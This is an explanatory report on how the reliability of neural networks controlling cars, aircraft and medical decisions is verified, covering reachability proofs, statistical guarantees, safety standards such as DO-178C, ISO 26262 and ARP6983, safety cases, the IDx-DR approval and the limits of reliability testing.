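# Verifying the reliability of AI that controls machines or decides about people: achievable guarantees and their cost

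## What is a guarantee about an AI decision?

Neural networks are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They now help control cars, aircraft and power systems, and they influence decisions about patients, borrowers and workers. Several professions offer guarantees that such a program will do its job, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word. Computer scientists try to prove mathematically that the program cannot go wrong in some stated way. Statisticians calculate an upper limit on how often it fails. Control engineers add a *runtime guard*, a simpler component that checks the network's outputs during operation and overrides any that would be unsafe. Safety engineers collect the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

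### A car behind another car

Suppose a small neural network sets the acceleration of a car that is following another car on a motorway. Researchers who write verification software use this situation as a standard test problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of a yearly comparison of such tools. The network has five layers of 20 neurons each. Its five inputs are the speed the driver has chosen (30 m/s, or 108 km/h), the time gap to keep, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead, and the difference between the two cars' speeds. Its only output is an acceleration command, which it updates every tenth of a second.

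A radar measures the distance and the speed difference, the network turns the numbers into a command, and the engine or the brakes carry it out. A tenth of a second later the gap has changed, partly because of that command, and the radar measures again. Engineers call this cycle a *closed loop*, and they call a system in which software senses and acts on the physical world a *cyber-physical system*. Errors can build up in a closed loop. If a braking command is slightly too weak, the car ends up slightly too close, and the next decision has to start from that gap.

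For the car, an engineer can write down what happens between one decision and the next reading. In the test problem each car obeys

$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = a, \qquad \dot a = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001\,v^2$$

where $x$ is position, $v$ speed, $a$ acceleration and $a_c$ the commanded acceleration, and a dot means "rate of change of". The last equation makes the true acceleration follow the command with a lag of about half a second, less a little air drag.

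The problem leaves out *perception*, the step that turns raw sensor data, such as camera images, into statements about the surroundings. The network receives the distance as a number instead. This is a large simplification. Tran and Xiang wrote in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (2020) that the proof techniques of the time could not handle closed loops that contained perception networks.

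Another network might read a patient's record and advise a doctor whether to start a treatment. No equation links the advice to the patient's condition a week later, so nobody can compute every outcome the advice might lead to. The right answer may also be uncertain. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that people may label the same image differently. Part of a network's measured error then comes from this disagreement. More training cannot remove that part, although better data collection can reduce it. Evidence about the medical network has to come from cases with recorded outcomes.

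### Specifications, proofs and samples

Nobody can prove that a decision is "good". A proof needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the car, it is that the distance must satisfy

$$D_{\text{rel}} \ge 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}}$$

with distance in metres and the following car's speed $v_{\text{ego}}$ in metres per second. At 30 m/s the car needs 52 metres. The specification applies to one scenario: both cars are driving safely, the one ahead suddenly slows with a command of −2 m/s², and the distance must stay large enough for the next five seconds.

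Sasaki and colleagues introduce the question as whether the cars collide, but the formula is stricter, since a gap of 51 metres at 30 m/s violates it even without a collision. The formula is also lax in another respect. A car that brakes to a standstill whenever the car ahead slows would satisfy it, but its driver would soon switch the system off.

The specification above concerns the state of the road, but a specification can instead cover only the network's output, for example "command braking whenever the gap is under 40 metres". Tran and Xiang note that most research on isolated networks uses output specifications, while research on closed loops uses specifications about the state of the controlled machine. A proof about outputs is easier to get, but whether braking at 40 metres is enough depends on the brakes. For the medical network, even an output specification is hard to write. Bensalem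 and colleagues quote a slogan of the field, "data is the new specification". If engineers could state in full which records call for which treatment, they would have little need to learn the rule from data.

A specification also needs an *operating domain*, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as places, weather, speeds, or kinds of patient. A motorway assistant's operating domain might include every dry motorway at any legal speed. The test problem covers far less, with the following car starting at 30 to 30.2 m/s, the car ahead at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and an initial gap of 79 to 100 metres.

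A *worst-case guarantee* is a proof that a property holds for every input or state in a stated set. Here the set contains infinitely many starting situations, and the proof covers all of them, including the awkward combination that a million test drives might miss. A *statistical guarantee* is a bound on how often failure occurs, stated with a confidence level and valid for a stated source of cases. It has two probabilities in it, which are easy to confuse. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, recommend writing them out separately:

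$$\Pr_{\mathcal D}\big[\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{guarantee}] \ge 1-\alpha\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is over future drives, $\Omega$, and the car keeps its distance on all but a fraction $\alpha$ of them at most. The outer probability is over the data, $\mathcal D$, that engineers used to establish this limit. It is needed because an unlucky sample can make a bad system look good. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the claim is that the car fails to keep its distance on at most one drive in a thousand, and the method behind it would produce a true claim in at least 95% of repetitions with new data.

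The statistical claim holds only for drives that come from the same source as the data. It can fail under *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases on which engineers built or tested a system and the cases it handles in use. For example, the test drives may take place in summer while customers drive in winter, or a medical network trained on one hospital's patients may be used at another. A worst-case guarantee holds for every case in its stated set, regardless of where the case comes from, but doesn't cover cases outside that set.

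To prove the car's specification, a verification tool computes the *reachable set*, all the states that the two cars can enter from the given starting states within the five seconds. If none of those states breaks the rule, the property holds. Exact reachable sets take a lot of computation, so most tools compute a larger set that certainly contains the exact one. If no state in the larger set breaks the rule, the property is still proved. If some state does, the real cars may or may not be able to reach it, so the property is neither proved nor disproved.

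A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property of the kind it covers. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool with an exact and an approximate method. The exact method is sound and complete, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with counterexamples, but for closed loops it handles only machines described by linear equations, which rules out air drag. The approximate method is also sound and can handle drag. When it cannot prove safety, the tool simulates random starting situations to look for a real violation, and reports "unknown" if it finds none.

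An "unknown" result can depend on the tool as well as the machine. In the 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, the tool JuliaReach could not verify a property of a four-rotor drone, although its simulations suggested that the controller was correct. Another tool, CROWN-Reach, proved the property.

### Reliability, robustness and safety

Everyday speech runs these words together. *Reliability* concerns how often a system fails in actual use. Bensalem and colleagues define the failure rate of a network $N$ as

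$$\sum_{x} \mathbf 1\{N(x) \ne f(x)\}\; O_p(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the correct answer to case $x$, the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the network gets the case wrong and 0 otherwise, and $O_p(x)$ is the probability that the case comes up in use. The sum is the chance of failure on a random demand, a measure that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also uses. The weights matter. A mistake on a case that comes up daily counts for much more than one on a case that comes up once a decade, and the same network has a different reliability on different roads. The formula also presupposes a correct answer $f(x)$, which is where the medical network gives trouble.

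*Robustness* concerns whether small changes in the input alter the output. If a radar error of a few centimetres turns gentle braking into acceleration, the network is not robust. Tran and Xiang cite findings that neural networks can react incorrectly to even slight changes in input, which is why much verification research has concentrated on this property. But a robust network can still be wrong. For example, a network that commands the same mild acceleration whatever the radar measures is perfectly robust, but it will hit the car in front. Some official documents use the word more broadly. Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework* reproduces an international definition under which a robust system maintains its performance in a variety of circumstances.

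*Safety* concerns whether failures cause harm. A car that regularly hangs back 150 metres is unreliable but harmless, while one that accelerates into the car ahead once in a million encounters is very reliable but may still be too dangerous to sell, depending on the failure rate that regulators accept. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, therefore treats reliability and safety as separate attributes of a dependable system. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, also lists them separately. In the verification literature, "safe" means more narrowly that the system stays within a declared set of states. Whether leaving that set would hurt anyone depends on how well the set was chosen.

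### From the model to the road

Every proof about the car concerns equations. The car on the road has worn tyres, a dirty radar and a driver in front who has never heard of the test problem. Li and colleagues give a compact account of what connects the equations with the road. They distinguish four things:

- $m$, the model: for the car, the equations of motion and the timing of the control cycle;
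- $x$, the products of design work, such as training data and the trained network;
- $w$, the real system, with its actual radar, computer and brakes;
- $e$, the conditions it meets in operation, including the weather and the other driver.

An *abstract guarantee* $\hat G$ is a property of the model and the design products, $(m, x)$. An *operational guarantee* $G$ is a falsifiable statement about the real system in its real conditions, $(w, e)$. An *assumption* $A$ is a condition on the whole combination $u = (w, e, m, x)$, and it must be possible for it to be true and possible for evidence to refute it. With $\models$ for "satisfies", they are related by

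$$(m, x \models \hat G)\;\wedge\;(u \models A)\;\Rightarrow\;(w, e \models G)$$

That is, the abstract guarantee and the assumption together imply the operational guarantee.

For the car, $\hat G$ is the statement that the gap stays large enough for five seconds from every listed starting situation. Several tools have proved $\hat G$. $G$ is the same statement about a real car. To get from $\hat G$ to $G$, $A$ has to include many assumptions: the radar readings are accurate, the car responds to commands as the equations describe, the computer delivers a command every tenth of a second, the driver ahead brakes as in the scenario, no third car cuts in, and the encounter begins within the narrow starting ranges.

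A small error in $A$ may be enough to make a guarantee fail. Tran and colleagues studied an earlier version of the problem, with harder braking ahead, a shorter initial gap, and a network trained on a model without air drag. On that model, their tool proved the car safe when the lead car started at 27 to 30 m/s and found violations at lower speeds. When they added drag, with the same coefficient of 0.0001, the tool found violations in all six speed ranges, so the safety proof held only for the first model. According to the equation, drag of that size reduces acceleration by less than 0.05 m/s² at 30 m/s. They called the result surprising and warned that a simulated machine never matches the real one exactly. Drag may not be the whole explanation, because the first model also moved in steps of a tenth of a second, while the second moved continuously.

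Timing is another such assumption. Sasaki and colleagues report that one tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, whereas the other tools model each command as held until the next reading. On a pendulum problem, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach proved that the controller met its specification, but immrax found a run in which it did not.

The formula also fits statistical guarantees. For the medical network, $\hat G$ might be that the error rate on patients like those in the records is below 5%, with 95% confidence, and the main assumption in $A$ is that there is no distribution shift. Li and colleagues use this assumption as an example because it involves all four components. Engineers can test it by comparing incoming data with the records.

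If $A$ fails, the real car may still keep its distance, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it. The formula also sets no limit on what goes into $A$, so someone could assume that the real car always keeps its distance, and the implication would hold trivially. A guarantee is therefore useful to the extent that its assumptions are easier to check than its conclusion. A workshop can measure radar error in an afternoon, but how the driver ahead will brake is much harder to predict.

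### What researchers assume in practice

Li and colleagues also manually extracted the assumptions and guarantees stated in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 dealt with verification, 36 with control and 25 with assurance during operation. This gave 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, which they labelled by subject, often with more than one label each. They discarded assumptions that no evidence could refute, such as "the environment behaves reasonably".

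Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the labels. Of the assumption labels, 53.8% concerned the model, meaning how the researchers had simplified the system and whether the simplification was faithful. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees, even though missing an obstacle can make a car unsafe.

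Explicit assumptions about neural components were rare under every type of guarantee. Those that appeared typically described properties from training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Most guarantees for systems containing a neural network rested on general modelling assumptions, with the network treated as one more smooth function. When such a guarantee fails, a reader cannot tell whether the network caused the failure.

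Many safety and robustness claims hold only from a narrow range of starting conditions. The car-following problem, with a speed range of only 0.2 m/s, is typical. Such a claim can be valid, but a buyer may mistake it for a general one. Broader claims are possible. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) contains a car-following proof with no time limit. The proof covers every starting state in which the gap is long enough for emergency braking to prevent a collision, and every controller that keeps its acceleration within certain bounds. The property it proves is weaker, because it rules out collisions but does not require a comfortable distance.

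These counts cover only what publications state. Li and colleagues caution that page limits and writing habits may explain why some assumptions go unstated, and that engineers of deployed systems may check things that academic papers omit. Their category for simplifications of the system is also broad, so it may include some assumptions about sensors or networks. Both points make it harder to conclude that assumptions are rarely checked because papers rarely state them. But a reader who wants to rely on a published guarantee still has to find out what it assumes.

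The survey classed few assumptions as being about human behaviour, but it left out research on the interaction between people and cyber-physical systems, so the low number is little evidence that such assumptions are rare. Human behaviour matters in both examples. The car's driver may take over late or for no good reason, and the medical network affects a patient only through a doctor, who may follow the advice or ignore it.

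## How reliable must the system be, and what evidence do regulators accept?

A specification such as the car's distance rule defines what counts as a failure, but not how many failures are acceptable. Aviation regulators set a numerical limit decades ago, and engineers still cite it when arguing about whether AI could be safe enough to control a machine.

### One in a billion flight hours

An aircraft maker in the United States can show that its systems are safe enough by following *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The maker's engineers list the *failure conditions*, the states that faults or errors could put the aircraft in, and grade each by its effects. The worse the effects, the lower the acceptable probability per flight hour. The limit is about $10^{-5}$ for a major condition, which significantly cuts safety margins and may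 injure someone. It is about $10^{-7}$ for a hazardous condition, which may kill a few people. For a catastrophic condition, which kills two or more people and usually destroys the aircraft, the limit is about $10^{-9}$, or once in a billion flight hours.

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That left one per ten million hours for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that it had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

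$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The $10^{-9}$ limit applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft, and two of the three figures behind it were rough guesses. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the total risk originally allowed. The FAA keeps the values because aircraft designed to them have been acceptably safe in service. It adds that they are not targets for the accident rate, and that a calculated probability of $10^{-9}$ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

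The calculation also leaves out pilots' mistakes, because the FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on crew errors. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response does not overload the crew, the maker may assume that the crew responds correctly. When AI takes over a pilot's task, however, the calculation has to include the probability that the AI fails at it. An advocate of automation could fairly complain that the AI has to meet a numerical standard that was never applied to the pilot.

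### Factories and cars

The industrial standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high, into four *safety integrity levels*. For functions that have to act at most once a year, the standard limits the probability that they fail when needed. For functions in frequent or constant use, it limits dangerous failures per hour.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or constant use) |
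|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

A level 1 shutdown system may fail up to one time in ten, which is tolerable where other protections back it up. In a table of software techniques, the 2010 edition of the standard recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at level 2 and above.

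Car makers use a related standard, ISO 26262, in which engineers grade risk by judgement. For a fault such as an emergency braking system braking hard for no reason, they rate how badly people could get hurt (severity), how much of the time the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (exposure), and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability). The worst rating on all three gives the highest grade, ASIL D. Each step down on any of them lowers the grade by one, through C and B to A, and below A ordinary quality management is enough. The grade mainly determines how strict the development has to be. The standard sets target failure rates only for random hardware faults, and at grade D the target is below $10^{-8}$ per hour.

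Because the grade depends partly on controllability, a fault that an attentive driver can easily correct gets a low grade today. In a driverless car nobody can correct it, so the same fault gets a higher grade and the component needs stricter development.

### Dividing a target among components

Engineers divide a target by working backwards from the accident, usually in a diagram called a fault tree. They add the probabilities of two faults if either would cause the accident, and multiply them if both must occur. Multiplication makes $10^{-9}$ attainable with ordinary parts. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a backup system has already failed unnoticed, and the main system fails once in a million hours. The aircraft then loses both about once in a billion hours.

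The FAA considers more than the combined probability of failures. One of its worked examples combines a hidden fault of probability $4 \times 10^{-3}$ with an active failure of probability $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$. Their product is exactly $10^{-9}$, but the design still breaks the rules because the hidden fault is more likely than 1 in 1,000, so the aircraft would too often fly one failure away from disaster. With rare exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is. This weakens the idea that a network could control an aircraft alone if its errors were rare enough, because the rest of the aircraft would normally have to survive an error.

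Multiplying also assumes that the faults are independent. The FAA therefore asks for separate studies of common causes, including shared specification and design errors, and events such as fires or burst tyres that could disable both systems at once. Independence is hard to establish for neural networks. Two copies of one network make the same mistakes on the same inputs, and two different networks trained on the same images may both fail on the same unusual image.

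ISO 26262 allows a similar division of grades. Two sufficiently independent components, each developed to grade B, can together meet a grade D requirement. A maker can also develop one component to grade D and the other to ordinary quality. A safe system can therefore include a cheap or poorly understood component, provided that something else meets the safety requirement.

### Why software is different

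A laboratory can measure how often relays of a given type fail as they wear out. Software fails instead when an input exposes a programming mistake, and it fails every time it receives that input. Nobody can look up a failure rate for a newly written program, and testing one to a rate of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour would take a single aircraft more than 100,000 years of flying.

Regulators mostly accept evidence about how the developers worked. The FAA explains that exhaustive testing of complex systems is either impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Makers may instead use *development assurance*, a set of planned activities meant to find and remove errors. The more severe a possible failure, the stricter these activities are. For aircraft software, they come from a standard called DO-178C, which has five levels,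 from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe down to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level C has 62. The objectives include tracing each piece of code to a written requirement and testing until the tests have exercised the code's structure.

There is no formula for calculating a probability of failure from 71 completed objectives. The case for the method is that aircraft developed this way have proved acceptably safe. But people wrote the software in those aircraft from requirements, so it is unclear whether that record applies to learned software.

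### Where learned components do not fit

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) summarises the main difficulties with machine learning, which the two organisations' joint aviation standards committee set out in 2021. Conventional engineering starts from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models, while machine learning starts from data. People design conventional software so that others can read and audit it, but nobody can directly understand the design of a complex learned model or trace the details of that design back to the component's purpose.

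Applying the old process unchanged would provide almost no evidence that a neural network is reliable. The code that runs a network is largely a few loops that multiply and add numbers. One test image can exercise every line, and assessors can trace every line to the requirement "compute the network's output". These checks don't show whether the network recognises a cyclist at dusk, because that ability comes from the numbers learned in training, not the code. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* concludes that assessors have to examine the training data and the validation method as well as the software.

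Rueß and Burton (2022) argue in *Safe AI* that safety engineering has relied on four assumptions: a responsible human can take over, the machine behaves deterministically, its operating conditions are well defined, and its specification is complete and correct before it goes into use. In their view, none of these holds for AI systems that act with growing autonomy on open roads. They also point out that sensor problems can occur without a broken part, as when lens flare distorts a camera image or a manhole cover produces a false radar reflection.

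In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) argues that complex learned models do not meet the standard for safety-critical use. He requires at least that the outputs are accurate for the intended use and that the same input always gives the same output. The second condition counts against language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. It is much less of a problem for a car's braking network, which its maker can freeze after training and run as a fixed calculation. Accuracy is the harder condition for such a network, because freezing it does not make its outputs correct.

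### What aviation asks of learned components

The committee's new standard (ARP6983 at SAE International, ED-324 at EUROCAE) sets a process in which developers derive requirements for performance and data quality from the needs of the whole system, then meet a list of objectives that get stricter the more harm a failure could do. It specifies no general error rate, and each project has to agree on its own thresholds. Once in service, a model counts as ordinary software, which is qualified if it is correct and not otherwise. Nobody expects a vision network to classify every image correctly, so "correct" here has to mean that the model meets the agreed threshold.

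The draft of August 2025 covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they go into service and do not change afterwards. It applies only up to development level C, the level for major failure conditions. Developers cannot use it to justify a learned component for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, where the limits are $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$. A network could still be part of a more critical function if an independent conventional component met the stricter level, since the aviation guidelines for whole systems allow this division.

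Even with these limits, agreement has been slow. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. However, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development, and EUROCAE has also given a target date of 31 December 2026. A second edition is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

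The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, is writing binding rules in parallel. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by how they relate to the people using them. At Level 0, the AI processes information without a link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person, and at Level 2, it takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

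EASA published its first proposal for rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics, which Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes as independent of any particular technology. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. The comment period closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. For Level 3, EASA has so far produced only draft technical guidance, which was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

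EASA mostly wants evidence and explanation from applicants. It suggests that authorities ask what the system is for, what it should not be used for and where its operating domain ends. It also suggests asking how the developers chose and labelled the data, whether the tests covered abnormal and extreme cases, and how the operator will notice if performance declines after installation. Developers have to connect the answers to the aircraft's ordinary safety assessment, and EASA insists that AI must not lower safety expectations. The existing numerical targets therefore still apply to the aircraft's systems, and developers have to justify how they use evidence about the network to show that those targets are met.

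EASA makes an exception for some AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need approval if people rely on unchecked output for a safety-related task.

### Cars without a broken part

When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, some driverless Waymo cars reached dead traffic lights and stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. Carchidi writes that the company halted its service for the day. A fault tree that covers only broken parts would not predict such an event, because it could happen even if nothing in the cars was broken.

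ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. It divides driving scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Manufacturers must make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe, then search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is low enough. The standard does not set an acceptable rate of harm, so manufacturers must choose and justify their own.

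ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both car standards to AI components. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which needs less consensus than a full international standard. It describes how to derive safety requirements for a learned component, manage its data, and monitor it in use. It also calls for an organised argument that the component is safe enough, but again sets no universal failure rate.

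UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires developers to produce a safety case, an argument that the vehicle is safe. The case must address long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and an independent assessor must review it. The standard does not prescribe a particular test or technology. After launch, the developer must keep measuring whether the claims in the case still hold.

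### European law and American medical devices

The EU's AI Act applies across industries. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life, but it sets no threshold. Providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Technical standards are supposed to specify what "appropriate" means, but they were late, which was one reason the duties were postponed. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as assessing borrowers and job applicants. The Act also requires human oversight for these uses. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

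For aircraft, the AI Act instead amended the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the mandate for its current rule-making, cites these requirements as the reason for the work.

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A machine with such components must also keep to its defined task and space of movement, which engineers can enforce with barriers and simple limits on the controls. These rules cover design and inspection but set no maximum failure rate. The wording leaves room for dispute over whether a network that stops learning before the sale counts as "evolving".

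In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may go on sale. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI devices to describe the model and its data, measure its performance (including in relevant groups of patients), and plan for monitoring. It judges the measured performance against the device's purpose rather than applying one threshold to all devices.

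Makers of machine-learning software want to keep improving it, but each significant change would normally need a new application to the FDA. Since 2022, American law has allowed the agency to approve certain changes in advance. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the planned changes, how they will be made and tested, and their possible effects. For instance, a maker might get permission to retrain an image classifier for a second type of camera, provided the new version misses no more cases than the old one on a fixed set of test images. Changes outside the plan go through the usual procedure.

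### How a safety case works

Rueß and Burton describe the main challenge as giving a convincing argument that an AI system is sufficiently safe. Their example is an automatic emergency braking system. If $S$ is the set of situations known to be safe, the system should satisfy

$$EB(S) \subseteq S$$

which means that when it brakes in one of those situations, the car ends up in another of them. The formula is short, but a safety case has to show why anybody should believe it of a real car. The overall claim might be that in its operating domain the system prevents collisions and rarely brakes for no reason. Three smaller claims could support it:

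- If the car knows where the obstacle is, the braking manoeuvre keeps it within $S$. The evidence is a proof about the equations of motion, together with track tests showing that real stopping distances match them.
- The perception network misses no more than an agreed share of obstacles. The evidence is a statistical bound from labelled recordings made in the operating domain.
- The system rarely reports an obstacle that is not there. The evidence comes from months of ordinary driving in which the system runs but cannot touch the brakes.

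The argument is the reasoning that connects these claims to the overall one. Here it would be that a collision can happen only if the network misses the obstacle or the manoeuvre fails, and that both are rare enough. A careful assessor will notice that the network could also detect the obstacle half a second too late. The developer then has to add a claim about delay, with its own evidence. Writing out the argument this way lets someone check the assumptions that connect a model to a real car.

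Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and pay less attention to evidence that it isn't. She prefers analysis that looks for ways the system could cause harm. Something similar had happened with the safety case for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway.

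Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias comes from how people write them and that a better method can counteract it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two researchers on dependable computing, propose that people writing a safety case look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each. The late detection in the braking example is a defeater. UL 4600's lists of pitfalls include similar challenges. This answers much of Leveson's objection, because the search for harm becomes part of the case. But it depends on someone knowledgeable and independent enough to search hard. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised that adviser's work too.

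### An approved network and its restrictions

In April 2018 the FDA allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a system that uses neural networks to detect damage caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. It gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. If it finds more than mild damage, it refers the patient to an eye specialist; otherwise it advises another test in twelve months.

The FDA's evidence was a clinical study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Experts graded the images separately to provide a reference answer for each patient analysed. The system identified 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild damage (87.4%) and gave the correct result for 89.5% of patients without such damage. Because only 198 patients had the condition, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as about 82%.

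The FDA approved the system only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of this eye disease, and only for photographs from one model of camera. It excluded pregnant patients, people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, and people who had already had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. A nurse can check whether a patient is within this operating domain by asking a few questions, which is much easier than checking whether a car is within its operating domain.

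The device misses about one in eight of the patients it should refer, a failure rate that no aviation authority would accept for a flight control. The FDA was comparing the device with existing care, and the agency says about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. The eye disease also usually develops slowly enough for a repeat test to catch some of the missed cases.

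## How low a failure rate can testing establish?

Aviation regulators want each catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The most direct evidence that a system meets this target would come from running it and counting its failures. The long running time this would require is the main reason some engineers want proofs instead.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose a system has the same unknown chance of failing on every trial, and no trial influences another. If that chance is $p$, the system gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$, engineers need so many trials that a system as bad as $p$ would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

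$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. So 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand, and supporting a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. For a machine that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for 10,000 units running day and night.

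*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, does the same calculation for driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

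These are the lowest possible figures. If one death occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the fleet needs about 435 million miles. A car as safe as the benchmark would fail the original test 95% of the time, and one ten times safer would fail it about a quarter of the time. Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which at the 2013 rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

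### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli of NASA examined the known ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They had in mind programs such as flight controls, which respond to new inputs ten or more times a second.

One hope was to fit a statistical model to the falling failure rate as programmers find and repair faults, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. For a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the rate would have to be below $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. The extrapolated trend reached that level after 23 repairs, but testers could expect to wait 340,000 years for the last of those faults to cause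 a failure.

Testing faster than real time works better, but only for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard is expected to take 1.3 years. A flight control system receives inputs ten times a second, so tests of that length would run no faster than real time. A shutdown system that has to act once a year, and is allowed to fail one time in 10,000, needs about 30,000 simulated emergencies, which a laboratory can manage. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) therefore argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they miss chances to reduce risk if they never try, though he doesn't expect it to be practical in every case.

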